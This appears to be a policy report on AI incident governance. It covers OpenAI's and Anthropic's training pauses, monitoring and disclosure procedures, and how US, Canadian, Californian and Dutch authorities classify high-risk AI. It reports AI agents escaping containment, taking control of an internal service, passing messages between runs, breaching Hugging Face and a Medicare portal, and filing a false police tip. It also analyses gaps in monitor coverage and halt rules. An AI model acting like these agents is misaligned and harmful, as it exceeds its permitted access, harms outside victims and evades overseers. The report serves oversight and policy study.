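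OpenAI didn't name the person who ordered either pause. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Two executives explained the changes to reporters, but their quotations in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* don't show who made the decision. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke about the urgency of the work, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

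The September pause was harder to follow from outside. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) places it amid mounting reports of agents "going rogue". The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to the probing of government sites. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's incident report tied the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause ended on 1 October.

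The *Preparedness Framework* bases its thresholds on what a model can do, so an escape alone doesn't require a pause under them. OpenAI had a more specific procedure by then. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

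This is one of the few published rules at an AI company that resembles an operating procedure. It has a trigger, a deadline and a default, which is to stop. Its main weakness is that three teams share the duty, and the rule doesn't specify whose judgement prevails if two think the alert is false and one doesn't. It also covers only the activity that set off the alert, so it can't explain OpenAI's wider halt to training its most capable models. Someone more senior presumably made that decision.

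The authority to stop a model is also of little use if the mechanism for stopping it fails. OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to a TechSpot headline. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Responsibility for Anthropic's delay is the clearest of the four, because Amodei announced it under his own name. The delay also had the least basis in a written rule, although Anthropic does promise in its policy to "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the power to approve development plans, but it has no procedure for ordering or ending a pause.

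### The case for executive discretion

The pauses support leaving such decisions to executives. Three of the four were not based on a written threshold, and only part of the fourth was. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped only when a rule required it, they would have kept training their models through most of this period. The people who wrote the rules in 2025 didn't foresee a model escaping from its training environment, but a chief executive could respond to one that did.

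Speed is a related advantage. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced the pause the next day. A board committee would have had to meet, read the evidence and probably ask for more. For urgent cases, the framework lets the company fast-track a report through the Safety Advisory Group and has the group's chair coordinate an immediate response with leadership.

Leaving a decision to one executive's discretion can also concentrate accountability. If a committee of twelve approves a dangerous release, each member can blame the other eleven, but an executive who decides alone can't shift the blame this way. Giving every team a veto might likewise make each one less careful, because each would expect another to catch the problem.

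This last argument depends on people knowing who decided, which OpenAI's announcements don't make clear. The company used "we" for the pauses, for the judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and for the restart of its largest training run on 28 August. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman or a designated person accepted Astra's remaining risk. OpenAI therefore has the concentrated authority this argument recommends, but not the public accountability meant to justify it.

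The record of pauses is also a biased sample, because it includes the occasions when executives stopped but not those when they refused a request to stop. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Nine days later the research model escaped, and OpenAI paused alone. Before the escape, Altman had been weighing a pause partly by what competitors would do. That is reasonable for a chief executive, but it is also why many people don't want him to make the decision alone.

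Discretion to stop is much easier to defend than discretion to go ahead. An executive who stops a training run by mistake loses some weeks and a lot of money, but one who mistakenly releases a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm, and has strong commercial reasons to make that mistake. It would therefore make sense to let any of several people stop a model alone, and to require more than one to agree before it resumes. A company would have to limit how many people had this power, because if any of several hundred employees could order a stop, false alarms would probably interrupt legitimate work every week.

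OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly does this for stopping, but the company has published much less about restarting. In its September account of Astra, OpenAI wrote that the large run resumed after the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not name who had confirmed this. At the end of the month, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November it required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Such a review binds the company only if the reviewer can refuse and the chief executive cannot proceed without the review. The *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership proceed without the Safety Advisory Group's review.

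## How safeguards become working controls, and what incidents reveal

Approvals often come with a condition. Suppose the launch manager's company approves a trial of its new chatbot on condition that someone watches for attempts by the chatbot to leave the test environment. The committee has finished its work, but six more things have to exist before the monitoring can start.

| What has to exist | For the chatbot's monitor | How it goes missing |
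|---|---|---|
| An owner | One engineer answers for whether the monitor works | Two teams each think the other maintains it |
| A configuration | The monitor is on, with settings that flag the right behaviour | Someone turned it off for an earlier test |
| Coverage | It runs wherever the chatbot runs | It watches the product but not the test machines |
| An alarm | A flagged event reaches a person | Flags pile up in a log |
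| A person who must respond | An employee on duty has the right to stop the trial | The employee on duty can only pass the message on |
| A deadline | The trial stops after 30 minutes unless the alarm proves false | The employee may wait for more information |

Gaps like these are easy to overlook because a monitor that isn't running looks the same as one with nothing to report. Companies often discover them only after something goes wrong, so incident reports are some of the best public evidence on this step.

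### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It used an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already had in a more restricted form, and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Working as agents, they left the test environment, searched for the answers to the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained access to credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

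The report gives enough dates to reconstruct what OpenAI knew and when.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service |
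| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A security tool flags new activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

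The alarm worked on 27 June, and people responded to it and identified the right test. But they seem to have lacked a rule that made stopping the default. The alert may also have looked harmless because it came from a hacking test, which is supposed to produce behaviour that resembles hacking.

That day, the on-call staff noticed that agents in separate runs were passing messages to each other, as another team had in May. But on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about these messages or understand why they mattered. OpenAI therefore closed the known holes and restarted the tests without its leaders realizing that the agents were working together. The agents were back on the internet by the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

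Hugging Face noticed the breach first and stopped it on its own systems. It knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report supports a narrower claim. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity against OpenAI's infrastructure that was separate from the Hugging Face breach. Investigators following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which led them to the breach. OpenAI thus learned of the first break-in because its agents had attempted another. Hugging Face might well have traced the breach to OpenAI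 anyway, because its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

#### Which written duty applied

No published policy clearly required OpenAI to monitor this run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties its safeguards to external deployment, large-scale internal use or a Critical rating. OpenAI was never going to deploy the prototype, and only a small number of employees used it. The company didn't raise the possibility of a Critical rating until 7 August, and that was for Astra.

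The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest, since OpenAI applies it "in some cases" to internal models that might get around oversight. That fairly describes what happened in July, but the document does not define those cases.

OpenAI could therefore leave the run without a suitable monitor and not clearly break a written commitment. It had, however, taken containment seriously enough to isolate the tests and restrict their network access.

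#### Whether anyone was monitoring the run

Conventional security tools produced the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but the run lacked chain-of-thought monitoring, in which other AI systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation was that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

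OpenAI did use such monitoring elsewhere, but its two accounts differ slightly on where. The technical report describes a focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads". In August, OpenAI also listed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its frontier models among the monitored work. Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions which research runs had a monitor in June.

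OpenAI also said it had intentionally left its usual safeguards off to measure hacking ability. That is a good reason to switch off filters and refusals, since a model's refusal to attack reveals little about how well it could. But it doesn't justify running without a monitor, which can raise an alarm without changing the score.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. An earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, and on 27 June they saw a real alert and let the run continue.

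### Wider monitoring and its cost

OpenAI's first difficulty after 20 July was finding everything it needed to switch off. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family had stopped. They later found one more version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. A company can't be sure that any control covers a model unless it knows everywhere the model is running.

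Besides pausing some training, OpenAI began to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*. It was still writing new training rules in late September, but it had already changed its monitoring. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower and more expensive AI investigators.

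This closes most of the gap, but coverage still depends on someone's estimate of how capable a model is. OpenAI had left the prototype unmonitored because it got that estimate wrong, and it could make the same mistake with the next unusual model. The technical report's goal of monitoring every workload that connects a model to tools is better, because an engineer can check whether a model has tools without estimating its capability.

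This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used, but only for the runs that OpenAI monitors, so Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" overstates the amount. If those runs took half of a company's computing power, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

Tighter security was more disruptive, at least at first. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure environments on 7 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the allocation of the company's AI chips to Astra-class models fell 59.2% within a week, while other classes of model gained 17.2%. Much of the computing power seems to have moved to other work. Even so, disruption on this scale gives every research team a reason to ask for an exemption, so the rule will probably hold only if a particular person can refuse one.

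### The Medicare breach and the false police tip

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs. In one run from June, an agent asked to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

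OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public rather than to the agency's 24-hour security centre. The agency checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

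The email was sent 84 days after the breach. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and better monitoring could have shortened that part. At least 29 passed after OpenAI knew. The company could have shortened that second part by making someone responsible for writing to the victim by a set date, which required no new technology.

In a statement relayed by Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had some reason to wait, because a search through billions of runs must produce many false leads. But it knew about a flaw in the portal that Services Australia didn't, and the agency could have begun to fix it without a complete account. OpenAI had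 been much faster in July, when it told a software supplier about a flaw within a day or so and contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI also pointed out that the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. This explains how the breach could happen, but it also means OpenAI applied fewer safeguards to a model that could still reach other people's systems. The company apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained that disclosure took "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). After the apology, he described OpenAI as constructive and open since the breach became public.

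Anthropic had a smaller case with a similar delay. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The tip seems to have done little harm, since it was marked as spam.

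Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several incidents involving real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A monitoring rule that starts at a high level of capability, like OpenAI's, could easily miss a case like Haiku 4.5's, because that model was far from Anthropic's most capable.

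| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | July |
| Detection by the developer | 19–20 July, after an alert about other activity | By 12 August, in a review of old runs | About two months later |
| Escalation | 20 July: OpenAI stops the tests, and executives and a board committee follow the response | 11–19 September: the warning moves from a public inbox to the prime minister's office | Anthropic suspends live internet access for internal evaluations |
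| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September | About two months after the event |
| Public disclosure | 21 July, by OpenAI | 23 September, by the prime minister | 9 October, by Anthropic |

Hugging Face got the quickest notice, but it had already found and announced the breach itself. In the two cases where the victim hadn't detected anything, notice took about two months or longer. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if companies notify victims promptly only when outside events force them to.

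#### What voluntary disclosure does to the record

OpenAI and Anthropic published many of these details themselves, which makes their failures easier to see than those of companies that publish less. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). Counting incidents is a bad way to compare companies, because a developer with no known incidents may have better controls, may never have searched its old runs, or may have kept quiet about what it found.

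Self-published accounts have a weakness too, because the company chooses what to include. OpenAI reduced this problem for the Hugging Face incident by having the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own conclusions.

Outsiders disagree with OpenAI about how surprising the incidents were. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of them. Chen called the cause "a combination" of models improving faster than OpenAI expected and things inside the company that it could change. The dates of the Hugging Face incident at least partly support the experts. By 5 July, responders had already found that agents controlled an internal service, so no one needed to forecast a model's abilities at that point.

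### Which new procedures have an owner and a deadline

OpenAI introduced several procedures between August and November. They vary a good deal in how clearly they tell an employee what to do.

| Procedure | Who has to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the most severe monitoring alerts | Safety, security and research teams together | 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or pause |
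| Central halt system | Whoever may order a halt | 35 seconds from the order |
| Disclosure of a case that is ready to publish | Safety and alignment teams review it | 6 business days |
| Disclosure after a minor investigation | Safety and alignment teams review it | 12 business days |
| Disclosure after a larger investigation | Safety and alignment teams review it | None |
| Safety documentation for frontier training | The general rule names nobody | Before the run continues |
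| Review between research, internal use and release | The general rule names nobody | Before the model moves on |

Only the alert procedure and the two faster disclosure tracks have both an identifiable owner and a time limit. But the owner in each case is one or more teams, so no single employee is accountable for a missed deadline.

#### Disclosure within 6 or 12 business days

Under the disclosure procedure, any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected incident. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. If the reviewers overrule an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, the employee can appeal to senior leadership. The *Preparedness Framework* provides no such appeal for launch decisions.

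The time limits would have made a difference in the Medicare case if they had applied. OpenAI had certainly recorded the breach by 12 August, and 12 business days from then would have ended on 28 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia almost two weeks after that.

But they probably wouldn't have applied. Fried and Sabin report that the slowest track, which has no fixed limit, is generally for complex cases involving third parties. A breach of a foreign government's portal would likely be on that track. The procedure is therefore stricter about incidents that stay inside OpenAI than about those where an outsider most needs a warning. OpenAI has reasons to delay publication, since details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to a private warning to the victim, for which a short deadline would be safer and more useful. OpenAI "may" issue an initial notice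 before an investigation is complete, but it isn't required to. The targets are also voluntary, and legal or security obligations can delay publication.

#### Alarms and the 35-second halt

The 30-minute rule corrects the mistake of 27 June more directly than any other change. On that day, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now they are expected to pause a run unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false, and the alert that day was real. But the rule would have helped only if the monitoring system had given that alert the highest priority, which is reserved for likely violations of a critical security boundary.

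The halt system's 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so the system would have made no difference on 27 June, when nobody gave one. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. If every step took as long as its target allows, about an hour would pass between the first suspicion and the halt: 30 minutes for the alert, 30 for the teams' decision and 35 seconds for the halt system. That is far better than the three weeks between 27 June and 20 July, though the halt system would account for only about 1% of the hour.

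OpenAI has begun to automate its response to the most urgent cases. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an automatic stop triggered when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI's technical report also describes work on ending evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond. Both measures are sensible because the safe outcome no longer depends on someone being awake and willing to interrupt a colleague's experiment, though they will cause some false alarms.

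The technical report also promises to clarify who makes decisions during an incident, including whether to pause an activity, notify affected parties or approve a restart. OpenAI handled all three badly that summer: it let the run continue on 27 June, restarted the tests on 7 July and waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Naming a person to make each decision would probably prevent more harm than a faster halt.

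#### Safety documentation and reviews at each stage

OpenAI's rules on documentation and review tie deadlines to events, such as a model's release. These deadlines can work better than a fixed number of days because missing one holds up the project, which gives the research team a reason to finish the paperwork.

Ideally, the training documents would be "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

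As worded, this requirement concerns training runs, so it wouldn't have covered the evaluations during which agents broke into Hugging Face. The review between stages wouldn't have caught the prototype either, because the prototype never left the research stage. The requirement fits the Medicare case better, since that breach happened during training. A similar rule for evaluations could have forced a useful conversation on 7 July. Before restarting the tests, someone would have had to explain in writing why agents had taken control of an internal service and why they wouldn't do so again. To answer honestly, that person would have had to ask the on-call staff what they had seen in June. For a model that stays in research and is only tested, OpenAI still relies mainly on containment, monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts.

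## How governments decide which AI systems count as high risk

Governments mostly sort AI systems by what an agency uses them for, so the same language model can count as high-risk when it screens benefit claims but not when it drafts a newsletter. AI companies instead sort models by what the models could help someone do.

Most governments use a similar process, in which a central body defines a class of risky uses and the organisation responsible for a system decides whether the system belongs to that class. The main duties apply only to systems in the class. An organisation that decides its system falls outside the class avoids those duties without breaking a rule or asking for a waiver.

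| Government | What decides the class | Who classifies | What the class triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a consequential decision | The agency | Seven minimum practices, including testing and appeals |
| Canada | Points on a questionnaire | The department | Duties that grow over four levels |
| California | Whether the system assists or replaces a human decision with significant effects | The agency | An entry in a yearly inventory |
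| European Union | Whether the use is on a list and no exemption applies | The system's provider | The AI Act's high-risk duties, mostly from December 2027 |

### The US definition of "high-impact" AI

Most US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies operate. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this single class replaced two from the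 Biden administration, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting".

An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, write an impact assessment that an independent reviewer comments on, and monitor the system once it is deployed. It must also train the operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless the system is a pilot or has a waiver.

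OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, whatever its impact. If an agency flags suspicious benefit claims with a points table that its staff wrote, M-25-21 doesn't apply, even though a wrongly flagged claimant suffers the same harm as if an AI system had flagged the claim.

OMB lists fifteen kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, fraud detection in public benefits, and hiring for federal jobs. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. OMB sees that explanation only if it asks, but the agency must publish a summary.

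The presumption is weaker than it looks because OMB attached it to listed uses of AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. If that wording is read literally, an agency that believes its hiring tool isn't a principal basis never triggers the presumption, so it never has to explain its view in writing. That would make the list almost useless, since the agency would have to settle the disputed question of whether the tool is a principal basis before the list applied.

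The class also excludes some uses that OMB itself says can pose risks. Later in the memorandum, OMB explains that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, but it requires the minimum practices only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.

### When a score that an official may ignore counts

M-25-21 doesn't define "principal basis". Under the memo, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of the process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Because the wording is "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, a score can qualify even if the official also had other important reasons.

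*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives the most detailed interpretation of the definition so far. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued the memo on 27 August 2026. It leaves the definition unchanged, and M-25-21 prevails if the two documents conflict. OPM consulted OMB, but the views are OPM's own, and each agency still makes its own determination.

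OPM asks what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision. If an official independently reviews the applicant's documents against the requirements and decides on that basis, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis. If the official just approves the AI's output or restates its reasons, the output is a principal basis and the use is high-impact. The classification therefore depends on whether the official had reasons that would stand without the AI's score, not on whether the official had the right to ignore it.

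Suppose an agency gets 400 applications for a job. A tool scores them all, and a hiring official may override any score. She reads the 40 top-scoring files in full and invites ten people to interview. Her own reading can justify her decisions about those 40. But nobody opened the other 360 files, so those applicants lost their chance because of their scores. Under OPM's test, the tool is a principal basis for rejecting them, and the agency should treat it as high-impact.

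She could avoid this by reading all 400 files, but then the tool would save her much less time. OPM's guidance is meant to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. A tool that summarises a file and points to the relevant page can still make reading faster, so the aims are partly compatible. But agencies that want the largest time savings will be tempted to skip the reading that keeps the tool out of the high-impact class.

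A score can also influence an official who does read the file. Someone who sees "34 out of 100" before opening an application may judge it more harshly, then write reasons that cite only the application. OPM wants officials to reach the result they would have reached from the source documents alone. An agency could test this by giving a sample of files to a second official who hasn't seen the scores and comparing the decisions. OPM calls for sampling and quality assurance when AI screens résumés, but to establish that the outputs are accurate, not to check whether they sway the official.

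An agency classifies a tool before using it, but the correct classification depends on what staff do afterwards. If officials who read every file in March are skimming by September, the tool becomes high-impact even if the software hasn't changed. M-25-21 requires continuing monitoring only for systems already classified as high-impact. OPM tells all agencies to make some periodic checks, such as on veterans' preference and accessibility, but those wouldn't necessarily reveal that officials had stopped reading the files.

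OPM applied its test to common uses of AI in hiring and concluded that tools that draft job announcements, screen résumés or summarise candidates are generally not high-impact if officials review the material independently. It takes a similar view of tools that rate and rank candidates, provided that an official reviews and certifies both the scoring plan and the results. OPM still presumes that screening and ranking are high-impact, which avoids the literal reading of OMB's list, and agencies must document any decision that they are not.

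In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed OPM's clearer instructions. But he objected that a tool can assess and recommend candidates, with "a pretty big bearing on an employment decision", and still be exempt from the minimum practices. He also said agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision. That shortcut is wrong even under OPM's reading, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision that a human formally approves. OPM's test is sound where agencies apply it honestly, but it requires far more evidence about daily work than the shortcut does.

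### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for their high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | High-impact uses in its updated inventory |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed, including help with reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams |
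| Labor | 1, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | 1 |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified |

The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

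The new labels may well be right, even though the timing looks convenient. A general office assistant isn't normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and cautious officials may have classed it as high risk by mistake. The large differences between agencies don't prove much either, since Veterans Affairs, unlike the National Science Foundation, runs hospitals. To tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or evading the rules, an outsider would have to know how staff use each tool, which a one-word label in an inventory doesn't show.

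Classification can also affect whether a system gets its own entry in the inventory. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may certify that they have certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one, but they must report high-impact uses individually. If an agency wrongly decides that one of these uses isn't high-impact, the public may have no separate entry to question.

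### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government rates automated systems with a score instead of a single yes-or-no judgement. Its directive covers any automated system that "makes or supports" an administrative decision, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system whose output an official may ignore is therefore usually covered, and any dispute is then about how strict the duties should be.

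A department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions cover topics such as the system's design, the type of decision and the data. The mitigation questions cover what the department does to reduce the risk.

Under the scoring rules published with the tool as of 2025, the level depends on the risk points as a share of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level 1, up to 50% is Level 2, up to 75% is Level 3, and anything higher is Level 4. The department deducts 15% from its risk score if it gets at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

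In an invented example, a department plans a system that sorts applications for a small grant. When asked whether it has a documented process for testing its data for bias, it first answers "no". It then writes such a process and changes the answer to "yes", which is worth two points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk points, out of 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Mitigation points, out of 50 | 39 (78%) | 41 (82%) |
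| Deduction | None | 15% of 28 = 4.2 |
| Final score | 28 | 23.8 |
| Impact level | 2 | 1 |
| Peer review | Required | Not required |

The system and the people it affects are the same in both columns. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that peer review applies only from Level 2, so the changed answer also removes the experts who might have questioned the quality of the new process. If the department instead chose a risk answer worth three points fewer, the score would fall from 28 to 25 and the system would again be in Level 1, without peer review.

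The credit is useful because it encourages departments to adopt safeguards, but its sharp cut-off is harder to defend. A department at 78% gains a great deal from one more "yes", while one at 60% gains nothing from several real improvements. A gradual credit would reward each improvement and give departments less reason to exaggerate any single answer.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one federal system place it at Level 1, with 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points on a scale that runs well above 100. The mitigation points earned no deduction, so the final score is also 30. At this level, the department does not have to obtain peer review, notify the people affected or analyze effects on different groups. The system may make decisions without direct human involvement, but the department must publish a meaningful explanation of common results.

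In Canada, too, departments classify their own systems. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official named by the department's head, responsible for completing, approving and publishing the assessment. That official usually wants the programme to succeed. The important safeguard is that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the assessment to be published before the system goes into production, so outsiders can read the answers and recalculate the score. They can't easily verify the answers, but they can identify which one determined the result. That is much harder when the classification depends on a judgement about "principal basis".

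### California's inventory of zero

A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use or plan to use (California Department of Technology, *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report*, 2026). The department collects the agencies' answers, but each agency decides what to declare.

In the first round, nearly 200 California state entities declared no high-risk systems. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit newsroom, pointed out that California uses algorithms to predict whether prisoners will commit new crimes, and that the state had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people.

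The legal definition makes the agencies' count of zero hard to explain. As quoted in KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), it covers any system that agencies use "to assist or replace human discretionary decisions" if the effect on people is legal or "similarly significant". It names employment, health care and criminal justice, among other areas. An agency could argue that a decision isn't discretionary, or that its effect isn't significant enough. But having a human make the final decision doesn't exempt a system, because the definition includes systems that only assist. A prediction of reoffending that helps an official decide about a prisoner seems clearly covered. To reach zero, agencies had to read "assist" or "similarly significant" very narrowly, or overlook systems they had.

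In June 2026 California reported six high-risk systems, some of which it had left out the year before. HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools* lists purposes including estimating whether prisoners may reoffend, screening unemployment claims for fraud, running remote exams at California State University and detecting students' use of generative AI. The state made this correction under the same 2023 law, after journalists named systems that plainly belonged on the list. The publicity probably helped, though the reports alone can't prove it.

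California agencies declared no high-risk systems, even though the state's inventory law mainly requires a description of each system, not months of testing. That makes low classifications harder to explain by the usual account, that agencies want to avoid work. Embarrassment or confusion about what the law covers may have played a part, and lighter duties would fix neither.

Even a correct inventory would omit AI systems used by the courts and the University of California, because the law does not cover them, LAist reports. But courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos.

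### What two audits found

Auditors can check classifications more systematically than journalists can. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. All 70 responded, according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Systems reported | 433 |
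| Still experimental | 167 |
| In regular use | 120 |
| Listed in the public Algorithm Register | 5%, or about 22 systems |
| Risks not weighed against opportunities | More than half |

The government had created the register after a scandal in which thousands of parents were wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of algorithms. The low share of systems listed there is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the government's systems were experiments or no longer in use. The overall figure for missing risk assessments also includes those systems, so the figure for the 120 systems in regular use could be better or worse.

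The auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, presumably because the EU's AI Act attaches stricter duties to high-risk ones. Ewout Irrgang, speaking for the audit office, told a broadcaster that there is "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky" (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

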